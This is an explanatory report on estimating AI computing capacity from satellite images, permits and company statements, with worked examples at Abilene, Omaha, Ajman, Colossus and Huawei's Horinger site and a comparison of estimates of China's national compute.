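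If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the analysts infer it from their estimates of which chips the owner had bought by the time the site opened, as they did for Google's Omaha site. For a Microsoft data centre that opened in the second quarter of 2025, they would assume Nvidia B200s. The reasoning could be circular, because they estimated SpaceXAI's chip purchases from its data centres. They say they avoid this by using only purchase data that don't depend on the data centres.

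The database also gives each site a cost, calculated by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. One Abilene building comes to $3.9 billion. Because the cost is calculated from the power, agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

### What permits and companies add

American data centres usually need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit documents list the number and size of the generators, and applications often include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' combined capacity provides a second estimate of the site's total power. This works less well at the largest AI sites, where backup capacity is increasingly often much lower than peak power.

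Companies also change their plans. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Some local governments don't put any permits online.

Company statements can provide details that photographs and permits don't show, above all the number and type of chips. Epoch AI trusts power estimates based on a known number of chips more than those based on cooling. Companies seldom publish that number, but Crusoe did for Abilene.

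### One building at Abilene

The analysts had six estimates of the total power of each Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports and others came from the cooling and chip models. The analysts chose 147 MW, which they judged the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than the midpoint of the range, which is about 165 MW.

Public figures make it possible to reconstruct estimates of this kind. The ones below are not necessarily the same as Epoch AI's six.

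| Evidence | Calculation | Total power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's figure for the whole campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's figure for the first two buildings, read as IT power | 206 MW ÷ 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe's chip count | 50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| The two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| The gas plant, if it backs up the first two buildings | 360.5 MW ÷ 2 | 180 MW |

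The size of the gas plant comes from a January 2025 permit application, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood summarises. A backup plant may well include spare turbines, which could explain why this estimate is the highest.

With 147 MW as the starting point, the rest of the calculation is short. Crusoe is not one of the giant operators, so the analysts' default peak PUE is 1.4:

147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

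105 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,300 chips

Each chip can perform up to about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, about 2.5 times as many as an H100. The building therefore has about 127,000 H100e of compute. An earlier version of the site's page listed 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, or 105 MW each. Epoch AI has since lowered the figure per building to 103 MW, which follows from Crusoe's report, but has not changed its compute estimate.

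The table shows how far the result moves if the total power or the peak PUE is different.

| Total power | Peak PUE | IT power | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 MW | 1.4 | 99 MW | 47,600 | 120,000 |
| 147 MW | 1.4 | 105 MW | 50,300 | 127,000 |
| 147 MW | 1.2 | 123 MW | 58,700 | 148,000 |
| 190 MW | 1.4 | 136 MW | 65,000 | 164,000 |

Crusoe designs its data centres for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. Peak PUE should be higher, because chillers use the most power on hot days, which are common in Abilene, so 1.4 is a reasonable estimate.

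### Comparing the answer with Crusoe's

Crusoe says each building can operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, this means 50,000 cabinets, or 3.6 million chips, which would need about 7.5 GW per building. Crusoe might instead have meant 50,000 modules of two chips each, which would fit its July 2024 promise of up to 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip) per building. But 100,000 of these chips would need 209 MW of IT power per building and nearly 1.7 GW for all eight, more than the campus's total of 1.2 GW. The power supply is large enough only if Crusoe meant 50,000 single chips per building.

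The estimate of 50,300 chips is within 1% of the count from the builder, Crusoe, but much of the agreement is circular. The third row of the first table multiplies Crusoe's count by 1,200 watts, 1.74 and 1.4 to get 146 MW of total power. The estimate divides 147 MW by the same three numbers, so it has to give roughly 50,000. The match doesn't test the estimate at all if Crusoe's count influenced the analysts' choice of 147 MW from a range that goes up to 190.

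The overhead factor adds to the problem because Epoch AI took its value, 1.74, from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72, the machine Crusoe designed the buildings for. Crusoe's engineers presumably used nearly the same power per chip to work out how many chips a building could hold. The agreement therefore shows mainly that Crusoe's figures for power and chips are consistent with each other, much as DeepSeek's chip-hours were consistent with its token count. It can't show that the building contains 50,000 chips, and Crusoe's "up to" suggests that the figure is a maximum.

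The chillers are better evidence because the model that converts fans into megawatts comes from manufacturers' catalogues and is independent of Crusoe. The photographs confirm that the site has cooling equipment on the right scale.

Oracle provided further support in September 2026, when one of its executives told investors on a call that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building. Oracle may only have been repeating the design figure, but a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. The statement supports the IT power figure more than the chip count, which Oracle did not give.

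Estimates can also be wrong about when a building starts operating, and at Abilene this mattered more than the fans. In April 2026 the database listed four buildings as operating since the start of the month. Then Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two, and the analysts halved their estimate of the site's current compute. They had judged the other two buildings partly by how finished they looked from above. In November 2025 Epoch AI had also expected the site to pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026, but even in September, six buildings at 147 MW each came to only 882 MW.

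The current total of 1,019,000 H100e still includes a guess of this kind. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so the analysts assumed Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 did from a similar stage. On that basis, they added both buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's compute, to the total as of 1 November 2026.

### Tests of the cooling model

Google's Omaha site provides a cleaner test. From the 14 cooling-tower fans at one building, each 5.5 metres across, the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat:

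144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The prediction was within 1% of the permit figure. The analysts obtained the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and Epoch AI describes the estimate in that case as near-perfect too.

Omaha also shows that a good estimate of cooling capacity can leave IT power uncertain. If 210.5 MW of cooling served a building with a typical overhead, its IT power would be around 175 to 210 MW. Yet the database lists only 79 MW for each Omaha building. Google may have installed spare towers, or larger ones than its present chips need. The analysts evidently trusted other evidence more than the evidence from the fans. The permit tested their estimate of how much heat the towers could remove, not how much power the computers use.

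For other sites, the analysts compared the model's output with the best reference value they had, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips. The output was between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The errors were larger at first, but the analysts reduced them by adjusting the model to fit the same reference data, so a fair test would need sites that weren't used in the adjustment.

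Epoch AI generally expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, a margin wider than any error in those comparisons. This is sensible, because a model is usually less accurate on new cases than on the ones used to tune it. For one Abilene building, the margin gives a range of 74 to 144 MW, or about 35,000 to 70,000 chips. The uncertainty is probably smaller than this at Abilene, because Crusoe and Oracle have both published power figures, and larger at sites where no company has disclosed anything.

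At Microsoft's Fairwater site, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over dry coils, so a cooling tower removes much more heat per fan than a condenser does. At Omaha, each tower fan accounts for about 15 MW. The analysts noticed the error only because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of the same kind, such as using figures for the wrong type of dry cooler, could easily go unnoticed.

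The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans, so the analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as permits and company statements. This is a serious gap because Amazon owns New Carlisle, one of the largest sites in the database. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as engineers pack more power into each cabinet, which would shrink the gap over time, but operators could still choose less tightly packed chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some H100s are air-cooled and that a government determined to hide a data centre could probably disguise the difference in cooling.

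### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Heim and Pilz raised their doubts about power consumption, chip type and chip numbers in late 2024, before anyone had published a database like Epoch AI's. With this method, analysts can now estimate power fairly well, provided that the cooling equipment is outside and they identify it correctly. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is rough, but accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one.

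The method estimates capacity, though, while Heim and Pilz were writing about consumption. A fan looks much the same from above whether the computers are busy or idle. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, but this is a general range rather than a measurement of any one site. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running.

The analysts are still unsure which chips the buildings contain. The three operating buildings at Omaha have the same estimated IT power, 79 MW each, but the database lists the first at 40,000 H100e, the second at 48,000 and the third at 111,000. These figures differ only because the analysts assume that each building uses the chips Google had available when it opened. If Google put older chips in the third building, or has since replaced those in the first, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of more than two even if the power estimates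 are exactly right. Epoch AI expects two more buildings of the same power to open in 2028, with roughly 300,000 and 400,000 H100e.

The estimated number of chips is the total power divided by the power per chip, so an error in either figure affects the estimate. At Abilene, the type and approximate number of chips are known because Crusoe published them. Heim and Pilz were right that the image alone would not have been enough, and Epoch AI does not claim that it would. Its estimates work as well as they do because American companies file permits, speak to investors and publicise the size of their projects. The compute of a developer that did none of this would be much harder to estimate, which is one reason estimates for China are less certain.

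A photograph also can't show who is renting the chips, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Abilene is again an unusually easy case, because OpenAI has announced that the site is for its own use.

### How much of the world's compute the database covers

A good estimate for one site is of limited use to someone who wants a total for a company or a country. The database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute at its launch in November 2025, when chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e, and 46% on 3 December 2026. It had already reached 44% by 16 September, when it included 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

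The analysts had to keep adding sites to maintain their share of the world's AI computing power, because the total was rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The analysts also began with some of the largest American sites, so each smaller one they add now contributes less. Many data centres below 100 MW attract little news coverage but could together hold a large amount of compute.

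Part of the missing share is due to the database deliberately leaving out, with some exceptions, data centres that opened before 2024. Many of these still hold AI chips, so coverage can't reach 100% under that rule, however many new sites the analysts find.

The 90% interval for the latest figure, 30% to 79%, is wide partly because the calculation divides one estimate by another. Analysts estimate the compute at known sites with the methods used at Abilene and Omaha, and the world total from estimates of chip sales. If they consistently overestimate the compute at known sites, they will also overestimate the share of the world's compute they have covered.

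Adding up many sites reduces some errors but not others. In late November 2026 the database's 96 sites had a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. If the sites were equal in size and their errors were independent, an error of a factor of 1.4 at each site would shrink to roughly 4% in the total, because overestimates would offset underestimates. But the analysts use the same cooling model, the same default PUEs and the same figure of 1.74 at many sites. An error in any of these pushes all the affected estimates in the same direction, so adding more sites doesn't cancel it.

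## Checking company claims from above: Ajman and Colossus

Satellite images can also answer simpler questions than how much compute a site has. If a company says it has finished a building's frame, anyone with a dated image can look for the frame without modelling the site's cooling or guessing about its chips.

In its 2026 study, the Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check company claims about two data centres. One is a site that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The other is Colossus 1 in Memphis, the first large data centre of xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, had earlier helped label the satellite pictures in Epoch AI's database, so the Colossus part is not independent of Epoch AI's work.

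### Resolution, price and the stages of building

The resolution of an image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. Free Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of 10 metres. Khazna says the Ajman data centre covers 100,000 square metres, which would fill about 1,000 of those pixels, enough to show its outline. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across, like Google's at Omaha, is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel, but it is 11 pixels wide in a commercial image at 50 cm resolution and about 18 at 30 cm. The Federation's author recommends a resolution of 50 cm or finer for identifying most equipment.

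Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the provider, the place and the resolution. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but users can't choose the dates. Buying a new image of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database every month would cost about $1.2 million a year, at an illustrative $1,000 per image.

Builders of large data centres go through roughly the same stages. They clear the land, lay out the halls, pour the foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and then the outer walls, install the cooling equipment and substations, and finally commission the site, which means testing it and switching it on. The early stages change large areas of ground, so even a blurred image can reveal them. Commissioning happens mostly indoors, so optical images are least useful just before the chips start work, which is the date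 outsiders most want to know.

The Federation's study suggests that the foundations of a half-built data hall may show how the rows of computer cabinets will run, which would help an analyst estimate the building's capacity. The analyst would need an image taken before the roof covers the foundations.

### Ajman

Khazna announced the Ajman project on 15 October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. According to the announcement, reprinted in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, the company had already broken ground, would finish in 15 months and would have the site running by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the two targets agree only if Khazna was counting from about the middle of 2024.

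The table sets Khazna's claims beside the images in the Federation's study.

| Date of image | State of the site | Khazna's claims at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | None |
| 14 October 2024 (10 m pixels) | Perimeter laid out, ground disturbed | 15 October: ground broken, running by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | Early stages of a paved road | |
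| 3 April 2025 | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground to the east | 21 April: steel structures complete, first phase due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Metal frame nearly complete, except at the eastern end | |
| 13 November 2025 (10 m pixels) | Roof well advanced | |

The claim that the company had broken ground was true, and a free, blurred image taken the day before was enough to confirm it. The claim was easy to satisfy, though, because starting to dig counts as breaking ground.

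The claim about steel looks false. Khazna's release, reproduced in Mid-East.info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the steel structures as "now complete". The image of 3 April was taken 18 days before the release, and builders could hardly have finished the foundations and the whole frame in that time. Later images show that the frame was still unfinished at one end four months after the release.

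Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", such as factory-made parts that had not yet been put up. The study's author accepts that the company may define the term differently. But readers of the trade press had no way to tell. Capacity's *Khazna expands data centre presence in the UAE* (2025), published the day after the release, described the structural framework as "now in place", a much clearer claim that the images contradict.

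Khazna disclosed the delay itself. In its sentence about the steel, it also gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, without mentioning that it had once promised 2025. A satellite image would have been more useful before that disclosure, in November 2024, when the site had the beginnings of a road and Khazna was still promising a working data centre within 11 months. According to the Federation, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the 2025 date was doubtful even without an image.

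The site had apparently still not opened by late 2026. In February the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, gave Ajman an award for its plans, which is only the first step towards certifying the building (Uptime Institute, *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, 2026). In April, Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* still listed the site as under construction.

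In August a Khazna executive, Greg Jasmin, said the company had almost 370 MW under construction and commissioning in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He didn't mention Ajman but seems to have included it, since Khazna was building 200 MW at a new campus in Abu Dhabi and 60 MW at two smaller sites there, and Ajman's 100 MW would bring the total to 360. Jasmin expected all of it to be live within 12 to 14 months, so some could miss December. On 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed Ajman as due in December 2026, more than a year after the original date.

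Epoch AI compares the Abu Dhabi campus, which OpenAI is to use, with Ajman. In November 2025 its analysts judged that the first two buildings at the campus were three to six months behind Ajman but going up faster. They therefore expected both to be running by December 2026, with 200 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100e. Their latest sharp image of the campus was by then a year old. Jasmin said in August that builders had enclosed the two buildings and put equipment on the roofs. A new image could confirm both points, but not his statement that installation was under way inside.

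### A project that had stopped

Cleanview, a company that sells data on American data centres, made a similar comparison in April 2026. Fermi America said on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction at Project Matador, a planned data centre. Cleanview's researchers checked satellite images and found that no data-centre building had begun to rise, and they saw no progress from month to month. Axios and The Washington Post reported the findings.

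"First stage of construction" is as vague as "steel structures" and might cover clearing the land and laying pipes. Cleanview's account comes from an announcement of new features in its product and does not include Fermi's side. The lack of any change between months is harder to explain, because it doesn't depend on what "first stage" meant.

Cleanview reported that Amazon planned a 7.65 GW gas power plant for a data centre in West Texas, and Amazon confirmed it. Cleanview says the confirmation came within days and covered everything in the report.

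Satellite images are most reliable in cases like Matador, where the building has no walls and so can't contain working chips, even if its owner has ordered them. Anyone adding up a country's announced data centres can use such images to exclude those that haven't been built yet.

### The turbines at Colossus

Colossus 1 began operating in June 2024, before the local utility could supply much power. A map the utility published that July showed an 8 MW substation beside the site and a 150 MW one still to come. xAI generated the rest of its power with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog.

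Local groups knew about the turbines long before the famous photographs. In August 2024 a Memphis coalition (2024) wrote to the Shelby County Health Department that xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines, totalling about 100 MW, apparently without applying for any air permit. The coalition did not know how many more xAI would install.

In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, obtained photographs from a flight by the organisation SouthWings and counted 35 turbines. That was more than xAI had applied for permission to run, according to the group's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. A sharp satellite image would also have worked. From above, a gas turbine has a round exhaust stack and a square air filter, while a backup generator is a plain pale box, so an analyst can count the turbines separately.

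The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, then made his own claims about how many of the turbines were operating. The lawyers arranged a second flight in April, this time with a thermal camera. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* reports that more than 30 turbines were running, which contradicted the mayor.

The legal position was less clear than the count. In its study, the Federation says that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and calls the 35 a clear violation of them. But according to documents from the time, xAI had no turbine permits until 2 July 2025, when the county granted one for 15 permanent turbines. Fortune (2025) reported that officials said an exemption allowed the temporary turbines to run without a permit for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson of the law centre replied that no such exemption existed for turbines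 and that the 364 days had passed anyway. Long-standing policy at the federal Environmental Protection Agency also required permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

So the count of 35 turbines mattered less legally than it did in news coverage. A valid exemption would not obviously have been limited to 15 turbines, and without one xAI had probably been breaking the law since 2024, when it had about half of the 35.

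On 17 June 2025 the lawyers sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI answered that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously. By then, satellites as well as aircraft were being used to photograph the site. According to the NAACP, new images showed that xAI had removed some of the smaller turbines and installed three larger ones.

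xAI later removed all the turbines without permits. The lawyers' timeline places this after their notice, though they complained on the day of the July permit that xAI was still using turbines it did not cover. The photographs and the threat of a lawsuit probably both helped. xAI also needed the turbines less, because the utility was supplying it with 150 MW by May 2025 and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn.

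The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit. The Tri-State Defender reported that xAI and the health department asked the county's air pollution board to dismiss the appeal, and that the board ended it with a 6–1 vote.

A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines, and the Federation's author concludes that xAI was keeping to its permit. This is true of the number of turbines on that day. But according to the health department's account in the Tri-State Defender, the permit covers turbines fitted with equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. An optical image can't show whether that equipment works.

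The same October picture shows a third substation, about as large as the 150 MW one. The author infers that it can also supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's figures. But the utility had announced the extra 150 MW in May, five months before the picture was taken, which weakens this match as evidence for the method.

The dispute has since moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Floodlight's journalists filmed them with a thermal camera on a drone. In its comments, the NAACP objected that the draft permit did not disclose 27 "temporary" turbines already on the site. In April 2026 it sued xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech in federal court, seeking an order to stop them using the turbines without a permit.

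### Whether a site is running

The thermal images from the April flight over Memphis showed whether the turbines were running, which the March photographs could not. A turbine reflects sunlight the same way whether it is on or off, but a running turbine is hot, and a thermal camera records that heat. Chillers and substations also warm up when they are working. A thermal image might have stopped Epoch AI from counting two of the Abilene buildings as operating before they were.

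Thermal satellite images are much coarser than optical ones. SatVu advertises a resolution of 3.5 metres, so each pixel covers about 12 square metres, roughly 136 times as much as a pixel in a 30 cm optical image. That is enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings and perhaps separate rows of chillers.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images often reveal the start of operations days or weeks before a company announces it. The claim is plausible, but the article is a sales pitch and does not compare any start date inferred from heat with the true one. SatVu published it eleven weeks before launching HotSat-2, its second thermal satellite. SatVu also promises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but they don't measure heat.

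The Federation's author is more careful, writing that useful signs of activity would "likely" be visible at 3.5 metres and leaving the question to future research. The Memphis images are better evidence than SatVu's article because they were used to answer a specific question about a real site. But the lawyers who commissioned them were a party to the dispute, and the camera was on an aircraft, not a satellite. Turbine exhaust is also far hotter than the air from a chiller, so the result doesn't show that a satellite could tell a half-used data hall from a full one.

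Even a perfect thermal image would leave most questions about compute unanswered. It records one moment, and a building may be warm because engineers are testing it before handing it over. On a hot day, the chillers have to work harder to remove the same heat. The image also does not show which chips are inside or what they are running; SatVu's own example of a site under load is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

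## Estimating compute in China: Huawei's Horinger data centre and the national total

Analysts have fewer permits and company statements to draw on for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, so their estimate depends more on overhead images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI does not name a user on the page, which it updated on 6 November.

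### Signs that a building is running

Huawei began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Buildings in the west and south zones later got enough cooling equipment for AI, but those in the north zone did not. The table shows how the analysts decided when each AI building began operating.

| Date | Evidence in the images | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete | None |
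| 11 June 2025 | Coloured smears on some of Building 1's cooling fans | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapour above Building 1 but not above Building 4, which still had a crane over it | No change |
| 12 May 2026 | Smears on some of Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Smears on some of Building 5's fans | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

The smears appear because many satellites record the red, green and blue parts of an image a fraction of a second apart. A fan blade that moves in that time appears in a different place in each colour. A stationary fan leaves no smear, so the analysts can tell whether a fan is turning, but not how busy the computers are.

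Water vapour is less reliable because it forms a visible cloud in cold air but may stay invisible on a warm, dry day. The lack of visible vapour at Building 4 in March was informative only because Building 1 had some in the same weather. Parked cars are even weaker evidence, since they may belong to construction workers.

Engineers also run the fans when they test a building, so the analysts could have counted a building too early. They could also have counted one too late, because they add a building to the total on the date of the first image that shows it running. Building 1 was structurally complete 107 days before it was counted, and Building 4 could have started at any time in the 68 days between the March and May images.

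The next building in the total, Building 2, is forecast to have its servers installed by 22 December 2026. Around 23 September, a local government announced that the building had passed a step called "completion acceptance filing". The analysts took this to mean that the structure was finished, and allowed three months to install the servers.

### From cooling to chips

The Spanish technology site Xataka reports the numbers behind the estimate. Epoch AI's analysts counted and measured the cooling units on the four AI buildings, including Building 2, and estimated that the units could remove 286 MW of heat. The site's substation can supply 304 MW, 6% more than the cooling figure, and its backup generators can supply 230 MW, 20% less. The figures agree well, given that engineers size this equipment for different purposes.

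Epoch AI lists only 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings, probably because the analysts assume that some racks are empty. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around the site, reportedly contain equipment, and the analysts apply this rate to Huawei's buildings. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives 217 MW. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings now running would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. A district average is a poor guide to one company's buildings, and the substation and generators give no way to check how many racks Huawei has filled.

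From estimates of Huawei's sales, the analysts inferred that the running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the peak 16-bit speeds as 752 trillion operations per second for the 910C, 376 trillion for the 910B and 989 trillion for the H100. A 910C therefore counts as 0.76 of an H100 and a 910B as 0.38 (the match with the 76% for racks is a coincidence):

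105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.38 ≈ 83,000 H100e

This is within 3% of Epoch AI's total. The result assumes that Huawei used 910Cs in Buildings 4 and 5, which opened in 2026, the year it switched most of its production to the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Building 6, due in early 2028, to hold 76,000 of the 950DT version, which would add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW. If Buildings 4 and 5 held 950DTs with the same ratio of compute to power, they would have 35,000 H100e between them instead of 62,000, and the site's total would fall to about 54,000.

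Even if the estimate assumes the right chips, peak speed may overstate Huawei's performance. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. At that rate, the site would be equivalent to roughly 64,000 H100s. They also describe Huawei's software as unstable and badly documented. But the 910C moves data in and out of memory almost as fast as an H100, which helps with inference.

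There is also the usual error in estimating power. Epoch AI's error factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 120 to 240 MW for Horinger's IT power.

### Why equal power does not mean equal compute

The table compares Horinger with two American sites, using the August 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Site | Chips | IT power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
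|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Meta Huntsville, Alabama | Nvidia B300 | 146 MW | 167,000 | 1,144 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |

Meta's site has less power than Huawei's but twice the compute. An analyst who measured Horinger's power exactly but assumed it used Nvidia's current chips would estimate its compute at about 194,000 H100e, 2.4 times too high. In this table, Horinger has about 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute. The 7% is probably out of date, because Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. If Colossus 2's compute per megawatt has stayed the same, Horinger would have between 5% and 6% of its compute.

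ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that China can't make enough chips to compensate for their inefficiency. It responds to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has argued that China can simply use more of them because it has cheap energy. Horinger's figures support ChinaTalk's argument. Matching Huntsville with 910Cs would take about 350 MW, which China could supply, and 220,000 chips, more than a quarter of the Ascends that Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in 2025. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also argues that more electricity would not produce more chips, and adds that although China generates about twice as much as the United States, industry uses most of it.

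So a satellite picture of a giant Chinese data centre can lead us to overestimate its compute, which a picture of an American one usually doesn't. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* warns that Chinese builders can put up a gigawatt shell much faster than chipmakers can fill it with chips. At Horinger's power per chip, a site with 1 GW of IT power would need around 665,000 Ascend chips. If the 1 GW included cooling and other losses, it would still need about 475,000.

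### Counting the country's chips

Analysts can't get a national total by adding up sites until they have found most of them. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried two other methods in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the supply of chips and got about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. His colleague Nick Corvino then estimated demand in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* and also got 2.8 million. They did not compare numbers until both had finished.

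Zakaria included chips outside China that Chinese companies can rent. His total breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source of chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 450,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,000,000 |
| Production in China (the remainder) | 900,000 |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal purchases, because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. Nearly half of the legally purchased compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 does much less arithmetic than an H100, but it has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it arguably serves users better. His total therefore understates how many users China's chips can serve.

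Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and estimated that inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest part, about 50,000, is for businesses that build AI into their own software. For this figure, he estimated American demand, starting from figures published by OpenAI, and assumed that China's was 40% as large. Another 45,000 is for government surveillance, military work and industrial systems, the part of his estimate he trusts least. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000.

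Since chips that serve users are not busy all the time, he assumed they work at 55% of capacity:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

For training, he began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, raised them by half in case DeepSeek had understated them, and scaled up to about 20 companies and state bodies. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training chips run for four months a year at 80% use, or 2,336 hours:

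298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

The two add up to about 558,000. The last step allows for chips in storage, in transit or not yet switched on, by assuming that only 20% of the national fleet is in use:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This one assumption accounts for four-fifths of the result. Corvino based it on conversations and other people's estimates, and gave a range of 10% to 30%.

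| Share of the fleet in use | National total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

Demand is therefore consistent with almost any total in Zakaria's range, so the close match between the two central estimates is mostly luck. One published figure points to the low end. Asia Financial's *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech* reports that China was using only 30% of its AI computing capacity in July 2025, partly because local governments had built centres in remote provinces with few customers.

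Corvino may also have counted some idle time twice. He describes the 20% as the share of the fleet operating at a given moment, but he had already raised the inference figure to allow for idle time. His numbers imply that an average of about 271,000 H100e are in use, including for training. If that is 20% of the fleet, the total is only 1.4 million H100e.

Rented chips are a further problem, because companies that pay for them have little reason to leave four-fifths of them idle. If Chinese companies do rent a million H100e abroad, those chips alone could do all the work in Corvino's estimate, leaving hardly any for the chips in China. Either Corvino has missed a lot of demand or Zakaria has overestimated supply.

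### Why a later estimate is higher

Later in 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027. The institute also counts domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. The two totals therefore cover the same sources of compute.

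The institute and ChinaTalk both put rented compute at 1 million H100e. They differ only on the chips inside China, which the institute puts at 3.6 million and ChinaTalk at 1.8 million. Part of the gap arises because the estimates were made at different times and Chinese capacity is growing quickly.

An official figure falls between the two. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese government research centre, said that the country had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Chinese officials have usually stated such totals in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>:

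2,592 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2.6 million H100s

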